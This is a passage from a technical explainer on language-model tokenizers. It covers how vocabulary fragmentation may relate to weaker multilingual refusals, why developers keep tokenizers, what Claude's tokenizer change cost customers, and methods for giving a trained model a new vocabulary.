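Shah and colleagues describe their results as causal evidence that safety depends on vocabulary coverage. Their main example is Sarvam-M, an Indian model that agreed with users no more often in less-resourced languages such as Hindi and Tamil than in well-covered ones, but much more often in Khmer and Lao. They attribute this to its tokenizer. But they also say its training data targets Indian languages, so the example can't separate the two causes. Their published regression includes resource level,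 language family and script, but not the number of tokens per word.

The closest study to a direct comparison is Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*. For each of 31 languages, they averaged Qwen3-32B's internal activations while it acted as an ordinary assistant and subtracted the average while it played other roles. The length of the resulting vector shows how distinct the assistant persona is, and its direction can be compared with that of the English vector. They related both properties to each language's share of web pages and to its tokens per character.

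| Property of the vector | Correlation with web share | Correlation with tokens per character | Which still predicts it when both are in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to English direction | 0.77 | −0.88 | Both |
| Length | 0.90 | −0.76 | Web share only |

Fragmentation looks important on its own, but much of its effect disappears after controlling for web share. Fragmentation still predicts how close a language's direction is to the English one, about as strongly as web share does. The two are closely related, and 30 languages besides English are too few to separate their effects cleanly. The study also measures internal representations, which are only indirectly connected to refusals.

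The same problem affects studies of model ability. *The Token Tax* (2025) found that accuracy fell as tokens per word rose in all 50 of its regressions, and about half of these results were statistically significant. It cautions that languages with little training text also tend to have more tokens per word.

Individual languages fit the fragmentation hypothesis poorly. Across the ten models in Nawal and colleagues' study, the average fetching rate was highest for Haitian Creole, at 77%, followed by Lao at 75%, while Hindi's was 58%. Haitian Creole uses the Latin alphabet, which takes about a third as many bytes per letter as Lao or Hindi. In the small Llama 3.1 test, Swahili and Bengali had the same rate of unsafe answers, 10.7%, although Llama 3's vocabulary fragments Bengali, which has a premium of 5.85, far more than Swahili.

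*IndicSafe* rules out script coverage as the cause of the differences it found, but its evidence is weak. It checked that two tokenizers could represent all its prompts without "unknown" tokens. Neither tokenizer belongs to the models it tested, and a tokenizer can represent a text completely while still breaking it into tiny pieces.

Too little safety data is at least as plausible a cause. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that models use similar internal directions for refusal in different languages, but separate harmful from harmless prompts most clearly in English. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that harmful prompts in low-resource languages connect only weakly to the English safety representation. These patterns could come from training mostly on English refusals, from fragmentation, or from both.

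None of these comparisons measures how much safety data each language had. A language's share of web pages is a proxy only for its pretraining text, and an imperfect one, since a Chinese developer probably uses more Chinese than the web average. Fragmentation may contribute to the gaps, but nobody has shown that it causes a substantial part of them.

### Filters and reward models with a different tokenizer

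Many services also run a safety filter, a separate model that labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe. A filter with a different vocabulary has to split the text with its own tokenizer, so it isn't affected by any unusual segmentation inside the model it checks. The filter will also have different under-trained tokens, so the two models are less likely to fail on the same string. Wolf and colleagues used such a filter, Meta's Llama Guard 3, to label OLMo 2's answers.

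A safety filter can also run into practical problems if its tokenizer differs from the model's. Telugu text takes about 2 times as many tokens as the equivalent English with GPT-4o's vocabulary, and 8.4 times as many with Llama 3's. An answer that takes 1,000 tokens in English would therefore take roughly 2,000 in Telugu with the first vocabulary and 8,400 with the second. A filter that used Llama 3's vocabulary and could process only 8,000 tokens at a time would miss the end of the Telugu answer unless the developer split the text.

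The same reasoning applies to reward models, which score answers during post-training. A single score for a whole answer doesn't depend on where the token boundaries fall, but scores for individual tokens do. If the model generates "lowest" as "low" and "est" but the reward model splits it into "lo" and "west", the score for "west" covers the last letter of "low" and all of "est", and the developer has to decide how to divide it between those two tokens.

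Filters also work less well in some languages than in others. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that an open filter missed 22.2% of harmful responses in Hindi and 4.6% in English. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), recent filters cover 17 to 119 languages, but much of their multilingual safety data is machine-translated from English. The Hindi result could therefore come from the filter's data, its tokenizer or both.

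### Would refusals survive a new tokenizer?

Replacing a trained model's tokenizer changes how every request is split into tokens. Ghosh and Jyothi give this as a practical reason to study non-canonical segmentation, but their tests cover reasoning, reading and mathematics, not refusals. Wolf and colleagues measured refusals but kept the original vocabulary. A real replacement is a bigger change because it also adds tokens with untrained embeddings.

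In the defence experiment, training on harmless prompts brought the model's internal representations much closer to normal but did not restore most of its refusals. If a developer changes a model's tokenizer and then repairs the model using only ordinary text, its benchmark scores could recover while its refusals remain weaker. Sensible precautions would be to include harmful prompts and refusals in the repair data and to measure refusals in each language before and after the change.

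### An experiment that would separate the causes

A better test would vary fragmentation and safety data independently. Researchers could build two tokenizers that differ mainly in their number of Telugu merges, so that Telugu's premium is about 2 with one and 8 with the other. They would use each tokenizer to train base models on the same text, then give every model the same English safety training plus either no Telugu examples, a few hundred or many thousands. Repeating each of the six combinations with several random seeds would show how much of any difference is due to chance.

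If fragmentation weakens refusals by itself, the models with the higher premium should refuse fewer harmful Telugu requests even when both groups were trained on the same safety examples. If that gap closes as the number of examples grows, developers could keep the old vocabulary and compensate with more safety data. A model could also look safer only because it understood less, so the researchers would have to test how well each model understands harmless Telugu questions and ask Telugu speakers to distinguish refusals from confused answers.

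A version that needs less compute could start from the models in the 54-tokenizer study. Giving them identical instruction and safety training would show whether refusals vary with the tokenizer. However, those models are small and may understand languages with little training text too poorly for their refusals to be good evidence.

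## Why do developers keep old tokenizers, and what does a change cost?

A developer has to keep a tokenizer only when it builds on a trained model, because that model's weights depend on the tokenizer. A developer that trains a new base model from random weights can choose any vocabulary, though other factors make a change inconvenient. Anthropic changed Claude's tokenizer in April 2026 and was using the new one in several model lines within three months, and customers paid for the extra tokens it produced.

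### Where the weights leave no choice

A trained model's weights are tied to its token numbers, so every model built on it inherits its tokenizer, including chat versions, reasoning versions and later releases with more training. Models trained from scratch, such as Llama 2, can use a different tokenizer.

### Data, loss curves and teachers

Developers usually store training text as token numbers, so they have to encode it again when they change the vocabulary. Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens would fill about 60 terabytes at four bytes each. But encoding the text again takes a single pass on ordinary processors, which is little computation compared with training. A new base model also normally needs new text, which the developer has to encode anyway.

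Comparing loss curves is a bigger problem. Developers watch the loss per token to see whether a new model is learning as well as the last one did, but changing the vocabulary also changes that figure. Playcode found that a short piece of English prose takes 476 tokens with Claude's older tokenizer and 636 with the newer one, so the loss per token on that text would be about 25% lower with the newer tokenizer even if both models predicted the text equally well.

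Rules for how many tokens to train on also need adjusting when the tokenizer changes. If the best amount of English training text is about 60 bytes per parameter, as Limisiewicz and colleagues found, that is about 13 tokens per parameter when a token averages 4.5 bytes and about 18 when it averages 3.3.

Distillation, which trains one model (the student) to match the outputs of another (the teacher), is a stronger reason to keep a vocabulary. At each position in the text, the usual method compares the two models' probabilities for every token t in the vocabulary:

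loss = Σₜ p_teacher(t) × log(p_teacher(t) / p_student(t))

The formula makes sense only if t is the same piece of text for both models and both have split the preceding text at the same places. A student can therefore learn this way only from teachers that share its tokenizer, which *X-Token* (Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues, 2026) calls "teacher-tokenizer lock-in".

Differences in how tokenizers split numbers can make it harder for one model to learn from another. Llama 3's vocabulary has a single token for each of the 1,100 strings of two or three digits, while Qwen3 splits them into single digits, so "201" becomes "2", "0", "1". An earlier method for mismatched vocabularies left all of these Llama tokens unmatched. A small Llama model that learned from a Qwen3 teacher with that method scored 2.56% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, compared with 12.89% after learning from a weaker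 Llama teacher with the same tokenizer. Sreenivas and colleagues avoid the problem by mapping "201" to its three digits.

A developer that distils its largest model into smaller ones has a good reason to use one vocabulary for the whole family. It has less reason to keep that vocabulary in the next generation, unless it also wants to distil old models into new ones. A student model can train on text generated by its teacher even if their tokenizers differ, but that text contains only the tokens the teacher chose, not the probabilities of the alternatives.

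### Draft models and the acceptance rule

A large model can check several tokens in one pass but generate only one. Speculative decoding exploits this by having a small, fast draft model guess the next few tokens for the large target model to check. *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) describes the general procedure.

1. The draft model writes k tokens, one at a time, and the program records the probability q that the draft model gave each possible token.
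2. The target model reads all k tokens in one pass, which yields its own probabilities p at each position and at the one after.
3. The program goes through the drafted tokens from left to right and accepts each token y with probability min(1, p(y)/q(y)).
4. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining drafts and draws a replacement from the tokens for which p is larger than q, in proportion to p − q.
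5. If it accepts all k tokens, it draws one more from the target's probabilities.

Suppose the text so far is "The door is" and only three tokens can follow.

| Token | Draft's probability q | Target's probability p | Chance of acceptance | Output from accepted drafts | Output from replacements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2/3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| blue | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
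| green | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The totals equal the target model's probabilities, so the draft model affects the speed but not the distribution of the output. The program accepts 80% of the drafts here. If that rate held at every position, drafting four tokens would produce an average of 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 3.4 tokens per pass of the target model.

The ratio p(y)/q(y) requires both models to have a probability for the same token. Suppose the draft model's vocabulary comes from the first seven merges of the toy corpus and the target's from the first eight. The draft model writes "newest" as "new" and "est·", while the target writes "newest·" as one token. The target's vocabulary also contains "new", but the target almost never uses it, so p("new") is close to zero. The program therefore rejects the draft, which saves no time even though the two models agree completely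 about the next word.

Designers therefore usually build the draft model around the target's vocabulary. In *Speculative Decoding with a Speculative Vocabulary* (2026), the draft model's output matrix has one row for each token in the target's vocabulary. Scoring so many tokens takes a lot of compute for a small model, so some systems score only a fixed subset of that vocabulary, and the paper's method picks a new subset of it at every step.

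*Accelerating LLM Inference with Lossless Speculative Decoding Algorithms for Heterogeneous Vocabularies* (2025) presents algorithms that don't require the draft and target models to share a vocabulary. One of them turns the drafted tokens back into text and splits that text with the target's tokenizer. The target model then checks the resulting tokens in one pass. The draft model never assigned probabilities to these new tokens, so the algorithm can't use the ratio of the two models' probabilities to decide which to accept. It accepts a token only if it exactly matches the one the target model picks. The method works only if each vocabulary can spell the other's tokens, which is nearly always the case because most vocabularies contain all the basic characters.

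Exact matching can accept fewer drafted tokens. In the door example, the two models pick the same colour only 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 40% of the time, so four drafted tokens yield 1.6 tokens per pass instead of 3.4. The loss is much smaller when both models are nearly certain of the next token, and it disappears if both always pick their most probable token.

Draft models are a weak reason for a developer to keep an old vocabulary across generations. A draft model must predict what its target will write, so developers often train a new draft model for a new target anyway. A shared vocabulary matters more to someone who wants to use an existing small model as the draft for a larger one.

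Other serving software creates similar work. For instance, a program that forces a model to answer in valid JSON calculates which tokens may come next, using tables that the developer must rebuild for a new vocabulary. A company that runs its own models can do this work before release, but the developer of an open-weight model depends on other people to update their software.

### Do developers simply expect little from a change?

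Lotz and colleagues think some developers borrow a tokenizer because designing and testing a new one takes too many resources. They also note that the reasons for the choice are "rarely documented", which gives the impression that developers did little or no systematic testing.

In their own experiment, each of the larger models, with about 2.7 billion parameters, took between 1,650 and 2,120 hours to train on an H100, a data-centre chip. Comparing six tokenizers at that size took almost 11,000 chip-hours, and comparing them at 350 million parameters took about 1,600. That is a lot of computation for a university group but not for a leading lab. Llama 3 8B alone took about 70 times as much computation as all six larger test models together, estimated by multiplying parameters by training tokens.

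The cost of testing is therefore a better explanation for small developers than for OpenAI or Google. For those large developers, a low expected gain is the better explanation. The choice of tokenizer made little difference in the English tests by Lotz and colleagues, so a lab that cares mostly about English would need large, repeated experiments to detect a difference, and might still find no worthwhile improvement.

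The timing of past changes also suggests that the practical obstacles are modest. Meta and DeepSeek replaced vocabularies after about a year, and the new vocabularies of Llama 3 and GPT-4o greatly reduced the number of tokens needed for languages such as Hindi. Developers seem willing to switch when they see a clear benefit. OpenAI may have kept o200k_base for so long because a change would inconvenience its many customers, or because it sees little to gain. It doesn't seem to have explained its reasons publicly.

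### Claude's new tokenizer

Anthropic gave only a brief reason for updating the tokenizer in Claude Opus 4.7, saying at release that the new one "improves how the model processes text". On its pricing page, Anthropic adds that the tokenizer contributes to better performance "on a wide range of tasks". It also warned at release that the same input could take roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. The price per token was the same as for Opus 4.6, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens.

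Opus 4.7 was the first generally available model with the new tokenizer, but a few companies had already used that tokenizer in Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model with restricted access. Mythos Preview launched on 7 April 2026, according to AWS's *Claude Mythos Preview*. Opus 4.7 followed on 16 April, when only a "handpicked group" of companies had access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's migration guide for Fable 5 confirms that Mythos Preview has the tokenizer "introduced with Claude Opus 4.7". Anthropic could in theory have replaced Mythos Preview's tokenizer between the launches, but that would have meant changing the weights of a model already in use.

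For the same reason, Opus 4.7 can't simply be Opus 4.6 with more training. Anthropic must have either started from a different base model or converted the old one to the new vocabulary, but it didn't specify which in its announcement.

Later Claude models reuse the tokenizer. Anthropic lists Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as using it, and its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* adds Fable 5.2. Playcode sent the same content to five models and was billed for 2,541 input tokens on Opus 4.6 and 3,191 on each of Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

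Sonnet 5, a cheaper model released on 30 June, almost certainly uses the same tokenizer as Opus 4.7. Willison (2026), in *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5*, counted the tokens in four documents with both models. The counts differ by only five or six tokens whether the document has 3,000 tokens or 56,000, which suggests that the difference comes from message formatting and not the tokenizer.

### Which texts became longer

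The new tokenizer produces more tokens for English and code but hardly changes the count for Chinese. The first four rows of the table are Willison's counts for Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5, and the rest are Playcode's for the older and newer tokenizers.

| Text | Tokens, older tokenizer | Tokens, newer tokenizer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration of Human Rights, English | 2,356 | 3,341 | +42% |
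| The same, Spanish | 3,572 | 4,747 | +33% |
| The same, Chinese | 3,334 | 3,360 | +1% |
| Python file of 4,279 lines | 44,014 | 56,113 | +27% |
| Instructions for a coding agent | 10,761 | 14,953 | +39% |
| English prose | 476 | 636 | +34% |
| TypeScript | 898 | 1,178 | +31% |
| JSON tool descriptions | 2,631 | 3,306 | +26% |
| JavaScript | 659 | 794 | +20% |
| HTML page | 1,131 | 1,302 | +15% |
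| Chinese prose | 435 | 433 | 0% |

Two of the English texts exceed Anthropic's upper figure of 1.35. Summerville reports in *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer* that Willison also measured 1.46 on a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Anthropic's range is about right for code but too low for some ordinary English.

The change also lowered Claude's token premiums, because it raised the token count proportionally more for English than for these other languages. None of them takes noticeably fewer tokens than before. In Willison's counts, the Chinese Declaration has a premium of 3,334 / 2,356 = 1.42 with the older tokenizer and 1.01 with the newer one. The Spanish premium fell from 1.52 to 1.42, although the Spanish text now takes a third more tokens. Claude's low premium for Swedish in Silfverström's comparison probably has the same cause.

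Most vocabulary changes have reduced the number of tokens in a text. Anthropic's change increased it, so the company presumably expected a gain in ability that would justify this. Playcode's sample of English prose went from 4.4 to 3.3 characters per token, close to the 3.33 bytes per token that Limisiewicz and colleagues found best at their largest budget. The extra computation that shorter tokens allow could have helped Claude too. But the match may be a coincidence, since Playcode's sample was one short text and Limisiewicz and colleagues studied much smaller models. Outsiders can't check how much Claude gained, because Opus 4.7 differs from Opus 4.6 in many other ways and Anthropic hasn't released a version with the older tokenizer.

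### What customers' bills show

Summerville works at OpenRouter, a service that forwards customers' requests to models from many companies. OpenRouter counts every text in its own units of about four characters, which stay the same when a provider changes its tokenizer. Summerville compared over a million requests from customers who had mainly used Opus 4.6 and then switched to Opus 4.7. The table groups the requests by prompt length in OpenRouter's units.

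| Prompt length | Extra tokens for the same amount of text | Change in median reply length | Change in cost for the same amount of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | 45% | −62% | −2% |
| 2,000–10,000 | 42% | +4% | +27% |
| 10,000–25,000 | 34% | +30% | +25% |
| 25,000–50,000 | 32% | +13% | +21% |
| 50,000–128,000 | 32% | +19% | +12% |
| Over 128,000 | 33% | +26% | +15% |

Costs rose by 12% to 27% for all but the shortest prompts, a smaller increase than in the number of tokens. Summerville attributes the difference to caching, which stores the repeated part of a prompt so that the provider can charge 90% less for it. In the longest prompts, 93% of the extra tokens came from the cache.

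The caching discount alone can't explain why costs rose by less than 33%, because it applied to the old tokens too. If the cached share of a prompt stays the same, 33% more tokens raise the cost of both the cached and uncached parts by 33%. Replies to long prompts also became longer, which would raise costs further, so something else must have changed, such as the share of text in the cache or the kind of work customers gave the model. The figures are a good record of what this group paid, but they don't isolate the tokenizer's effect.

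Anthropic calls the net effect "favorable", because Opus 4.7 used tokens more efficiently than Opus 4.6 on an internal coding test. That result reflects all the model's other improvements as well as the tokenizer change. It also comes from tasks the model carried out alone after a single prompt, and Anthropic advised customers to measure the difference on their own traffic.

How much a model writes can affect cost more than its tokenizer does. In a test by Playcode, Fable 5.1 used 99,072 output tokens on a drawing and Fable 5 used 42,560 on the same one, though both have the same tokenizer. One drawing is a small sample, but a factor of 2.3 is far larger than any in the table of texts.

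### Who paid for the change

Because the price per token stayed the same, customers paid more for the same text when it became more tokens. Not all of the increase was extra profit for Anthropic, because its model also had to process more tokens. The company could have absorbed that cost by lowering its prices, and it later did so in part.

The next table shows what it costs to use each model on text that takes a million tokens with the older tokenizer. It uses Playcode's estimate that a typical request from a coding agent takes 32% more tokens with the new one. According to Anthropic's pricing page, Opus 4.7 and later models use the new tokenizer, so the table assumes that Opus 5.5 does too.

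| Model | Tokenizer | Input price per million tokens | Price for the same text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | older | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 | newer | $5.00 | $6.60 |
| Opus 5.5 | newer | $4.00 | $5.28 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | older | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Sonnet 5 | newer | $2.00 | $2.64 |

Anthropic originally planned to charge as much per token for Sonnet 5 as for Sonnet 4.6 from 1 September, which Willison described as effectively a 30% price increase. On 10 August, it made the introductory price of $2 permanent, so Sonnet customers now pay less for the same text than they did before the tokenizer change. Anthropic priced Opus 5.5 at 20% below Opus 5, so it costs less than Opus 4.6 for text whose token count grew by less than 25%, such as Playcode's HTML and JavaScript, and more for English prose.

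Customers also had to adjust anything they measure in tokens. Anthropic told those moving to Sonnet 5 that their code would still work, but they should recount the tokens in their prompts and check their limits on reply length. A reply of 900 tokens on Sonnet 4.6 fits within a limit of 1,000, but the same text takes about 1,170 tokens on Sonnet 5, so the model would stop before finishing it.

Some customers can avoid the extra tokens by changing providers. Playcode cites Ploy, a company that moved from Opus 4.8 to GPT-5.6 Sol and reported using 35% fewer input tokens for the same work. Playcode estimates that Claude needs 1.5 times as many tokens as GPT for typical coding requests, which alone would mean a 33% reduction. Ploy's figure also reflects differences in how the two models work, so it is partly luck that the two percentages are so close.

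Anthropic's new tokenizer reached its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet lines in under three months, which suggests that the practical obstacles are small for a company that trains and runs its own models. Anthropic's spending on retraining, testing and new software is unknown, but anyone with an account can measure the extra tokens the new tokenizer produces. In 2024, by contrast, GPT-4o's new vocabulary reduced the number of tokens in every language on OpenAI's list, which lowered customers' bills without any action on their part. The developer of an open-weight model can't offset longer token sequences with a lower price, because the people who run the model pay for the extra computation on their own hardware.

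## Can a trained model be given a new subword vocabulary?

A developer can change a trained model's vocabulary, but must supply embeddings for the new tokens and usually train the model further to recover lost performance. With less than a billion tokens of training text, the best methods bring average scores on multiple-choice tests back to within a few points of the original model's. The model's ability to write with the new tokens and follow detailed instructions recovers less reliably.

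The amount of repair depends on the kind of change.

| Change | Effect on the tokenizer | Effect on the embedding and output matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Adding tokens | New merges follow the old ones | Both matrices gain rows, and the old rows stay |
| Pruning tokens | Some tokens and their merges disappear | Both matrices lose rows |
| Replacing the vocabulary | A new merge list, often with new pretokenization | Every token needs a row, and even tokens found in both vocabularies occur in new contexts |

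### Adding tokens that the tokenizer will use

Developers usually add tokens by training a separate tokenizer on the new language and appending every entry that the old vocabulary lacks. The extended tokenizer can never produce some of these entries. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (Purason, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "information", which an existing tokenizer might build from "inform" and "ation", and a separately trained one from "infor" and "mation". Appending "infor" and "mation" doesn't change how this word is tokenized, because the old merges run first and have already produced "inform".

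Purason and colleagues instead continue BPE training from where it stopped. They encode the new text with the existing tokenizer, count adjacent pairs and add merges for the most frequent ones, so every new token is reachable. They compared the two methods on 70 languages. When they added 32,000 tokens to Qwen2.5's vocabulary, the usual method left 10.5% of the new tokens unreachable by merges and used 9.6% more tokens to encode text than continued training did. The difference was only 3% to 4% for Llama 3, partly because its tokenizer checks whether a whole word is in the vocabulary before it starts merging.

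### Pruning without breaking the merges

The rarest tokens in a text are not always safe to remove. In the toy vocabulary from the explanation of BPE, "est" never appears in the encoded text, but the tokenizer must build it before it can build "est·" and then "newest·". Purason and colleagues therefore remove only tokens that no later merge uses, starting with the rarest. In the toy vocabulary, "low" and "newest·" can be removed at the start. Once "newest·" is gone, "new" and "est·" can be removed too.

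This method removed 80,000 of the 128,000 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B without a noticeable loss on tests in Estonian and English. Translation quality dropped sooner than multiple-choice scores. The model can still process text in other languages, but that text takes more tokens, at worst one per byte.

Pruning can also make room for new tokens. Purason and colleagues replaced 16,000 of Llama 3.2 3B's tokens with Estonian ones. Estonian text then took 41% fewer tokens, going from 2.64 to 4.46 bytes per token, while English stayed at 4.86. When they trained this model and an unmodified copy on the same 24 billion characters of Estonian and English, the modified model took 26% less time. It was slightly worse at translating into Estonian (0.822 against 0.835 on an automatic score). It also scored lower on Estonian reading comprehension (48.7% against 52.9%), although the margins of error overlap.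 Most other results were about equal.

### Copying and averaging embeddings

Every new token needs a row of numbers in the embedding matrix. Random numbers work badly, so the simplest practical method reuses the old rows. Gee, Rigutini and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Vocabulary Transfer for Language Model Compression*, copy the row of any token that exists in both vocabularies. For a new token, they split its text with the old tokenizer and average the rows of the resulting pieces t₁ to tₙ:

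e_new(t) = (e_old(t₁) + … + e_old(tₙ)) / n

Suppose each row has only two values, and the old vocabulary has "low" at (4, 0) and "est·" at (0, 2). The new vocabulary keeps "low" and adds "lowest·".

| New token | Old pieces | Calculation | New row |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | copy | (4, 0) |
| lowest· | low, est· | ((4, 0) + (0, 2)) / 2 | (2, 1) |

Gee and colleagues tested the method on BERT, an older model that classifies text but doesn't write it. With a vocabulary built for medical text, the average input shrank from 31 to 21 tokens and the model ran 1.4 times as fast. After one pass of further training on the medical texts and then training on the task itself, the F1 score was practically unchanged, at 90.77 against 90.80 with the original vocabulary. When the new tokens started from random embedding rows instead, the score was 82.57.

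Averaging works less well for models that generate text. An average ignores the order of the pieces, and the pieces often have little to do with the word's meaning. *Token Distillation* (Dobler, Elliott and de Melo, 2025) gives the example of "palatable", which a tokenizer may split into "pal", "at" and "able". None of the rows for those pieces has anything to do with taste. The model builds up the meaning gradually as its layers combine the three pieces, so no average of the rows can contain it.

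In the output matrix, a new token's score is the average of its pieces' scores, which can also make the correct token unlikely. Suppose the model is about to write "lowest" and scores "low" at 6 and "est·" at −4, because "est·" never begins a word. The new token "lowest·" then scores 1. Since probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the score, "lowest·" is e⁵, or about 150, times less likely than "low".

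Copying embeddings isn't always right either. In *Zero-Shot Tokenizer Transfer*, Minixhofer, Ponti and Vulić (2024) kept GPT-2's vocabulary and embeddings but changed the rule for splitting text. The model's error rose from 0.930 to 1.005 bits per character. A token's embedding therefore reflects how the old tokenizer used the token as well as the token's text.

### Averaging similar tokens

Dobler and de Melo (2023), in *FOCUS*, replace the average of a token's pieces with an average of tokens that have similar meanings. They first train a small, separate set of word vectors on text split with the new tokenizer. These vectors show how similar a new token is to each token s that both vocabularies share. The similarities become weights aₛ that add up to 1:

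e_new(t) = Σₛ aₛ × e_old(s)

If "lowest·" gets a weight of 0.8 for "low", whose embedding is (4, 0), and 0.2 for "new", whose embedding is (2, 2), its embedding row is (3.6, 0.4). The method needs no bilingual dictionary, but Dobler and de Melo tested it only on models similar to BERT. Later tests on models that generate text show that it provides a starting point but does not fully repair the model.

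### Predicting embeddings with another network

Minixhofer and colleagues train a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs weights for another network. Their method, ZeTT, repeats four steps.

1. The program builds a random vocabulary from common strings in a sample of text, adding noise so that the vocabularies differ widely.
2. The hypernetwork reads the old pieces of each new token in order and predicts the token's rows.
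3. The language model, whose own weights stay fixed, predicts the text using those rows.
4. The program adjusts the hypernetwork to reduce this loss:

loss = prediction loss + α × average distance between predicted and original rows of shared tokens

The constant α sets how strongly the hypernetwork must keep to the original rows. For Mistral-7B, the hypernetwork has 678 million weights and trained on about 3.3 billion tokens. After that, it can produce embeddings for a new tokenizer with no further training.

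The table shows average scores for Mistral-7B after switching to GPT-2's tokenizer for English and to the tokenizer of StarCoder, a programming model, for code. StarCoder's tokenizer encodes code in about 10% fewer tokens.

| Method | English, five tests | Code, five languages |
|---|---|---|
| Original tokenizer | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Original tokenizer, 800 million tokens of further training | 76.8% | 26.7% |
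| FOCUS, no training | 55.6% | 13.3% |
| FOCUS, 800 million tokens | 68.7% | 22.6% |
| ZeTT, no training | 73.0% | 23.2% |
| ZeTT, 800 million tokens | 74.9% | 27.6% |

Without training, the FOCUS model solved none of the Python exercises. With further training, the ZeTT model came within two points of the original model in English but still lost five points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

ZeTT lost more accuracy when the new vocabulary was for another language. A German vocabulary cut the number of tokens by 37%, but accuracy on a translated version of MMLU fell from 51.6% to 43.7%. For Russian, the number of tokens fell by 47% and accuracy dropped from 49.9% to 35.1%, on a test where guessing would score 25%. These results come from changing only the embeddings, and further training would probably recover part of the loss.

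### Matching the model's internal states

Token Distillation uses the model itself to find what a new token's row should contain. The model first reads a sentence such as "a palatable meal" with the old pieces, and the program records its hidden states, the vectors it computes at each position. Then the model reads the same sentence with "palatable" as one token. The program adjusts only that token's embedding e until the states at later positions, such as "meal", are as close as possible to the recorded ones:

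loss(e) = average over later positions of |h_new(e) − h_old|²

Token Distillation needs at most 25 short text snippets for each new token, and one GPU can process 2,500 new tokens in under ten minutes. On medical tests, eight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters averaged 66.5% with their original tokenizers. With new tokens added, they averaged 60.8% when each new embedding was the mean of the embeddings of the token's old subwords, 63.0% when the new embeddings were trained to predict the next token, and 64.6% with Token Distillation.

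In a stricter test, the models had to define the new words. They gave correct definitions for 96% of words with the original tokenizer, 19% with averaged embeddings and 74% with Token Distillation. The 74% average includes one model that failed completely. That model uses a single matrix for both input and output, and the method gave its new rows extremely large values. Adding a small next-token loss fixed the problem and raised the average to 83%.

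Dobler and colleagues also chose tokens to shorten text as much as possible. With 5,000 French tokens and 100 snippets for each, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B needed 21% fewer tokens, and its score on French tests rose from 72.1% to 72.2%. With 1,000 Arabic tokens, Mistral-7B needed 36% fewer tokens, but its score fell from 47.4% to 44.2%. Moderate further training raised it to 47.5%.

These tests mostly measure how well the model reads the new tokens. Token Distillation can't learn rows for the output matrix, because the original model assigns no probability to tokens outside its vocabulary. If the developer sets those rows to zero, the model can read the new tokens but isn't trained to write them, so prompts get shorter but replies may not. A next-token loss can train the output rows separately.

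### Matching the attention layers

Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl (2025), in *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer*, compare what passes between words inside the model. In an attention layer, each position collects information from earlier positions as a weighted sum of their value vectors. The method, MATT, cuts the text into the shortest segments whose boundaries both tokenizers share. For each pair of segments, it adds up everything that the last token of segment i collects from the tokens of segment j. If cᵢⱼ is this sum in the original model and c′ᵢⱼ the sum with the new tokenizer, then for m segments

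loss = 2 / (m(m + 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ≤ᵢ |cᵢⱼ − c′ᵢⱼ|²

The factor in front turns the sum over all pairs into an average. Training changes only the embeddings of new tokens, which are initialized with FOCUS. It also needs only part of the network, since the researchers apply the loss about a third of the way up the layers and skip the rest.

Researchers added over 80,000 tokens to the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 3 12B to improve its Ukrainian, which reduced the number of tokens needed for Ukrainian text by a third. Training with MATT then took seven hours and used about 240 million tokens. In the table, comprehension is the average accuracy on two multiple-choice tests, and the translation columns give BLEU, a score for overlap with a human translation.

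| Method | Time | Comprehension | Ukrainian to English | English to Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tokenizer | – | 78.2% | 26.3 | 14.4 |
| FOCUS | no training | 43.0% | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| FOCUS, then next-token training | 7 h | 73.8% | 23.0 | 4.3 |
| Token Distillation | 8 h 20 min | 71.1% | 21.9 | 0.0 |
| MATT | 7 h | 77.3% | 27.9 | 8.7 |

Comprehension almost fully recovers with MATT, but translation into Ukrainian keeps only about 60% of its original score. Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl describe the quality as balanced across both directions, which is too generous on this test. On another test of English-to-Ukrainian translation, the score rose from 3.5 to 4.7, though both scores are low. Token Distillation probably scores zero because it includes no training for output. The model understands Ukrainian in the new tokens but can't write it.

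Smaller models lost more performance. Across Arabic, German, Japanese and Swahili, MATT lowered Gemma 3 4B's scores from 58.3% to 55.2% on comprehension and from 10.8 to 6.1 on tests that require writing. Qwen3 4B's comprehension score fell from 61.1% to 54.0%. MATT also can't teach a model a new language, because it copies the original model's internal behaviour. Qwen3 4B barely understood Swahili to begin with, and MATT can at best preserve that level.

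### Why probabilities from two tokenizers don't line up

A developer can also use the original model as the teacher and the model with the new tokenizer as the student. Ordinary distillation fails here because the two models split text into different tokens, whose positions don't match.

One workaround, rank matching, sorts each model's probabilities and compares the largest with the largest, the next with the next, and so on:

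loss = Σᵣ |p_teacher(r-th largest) − p_student(r-th largest)|

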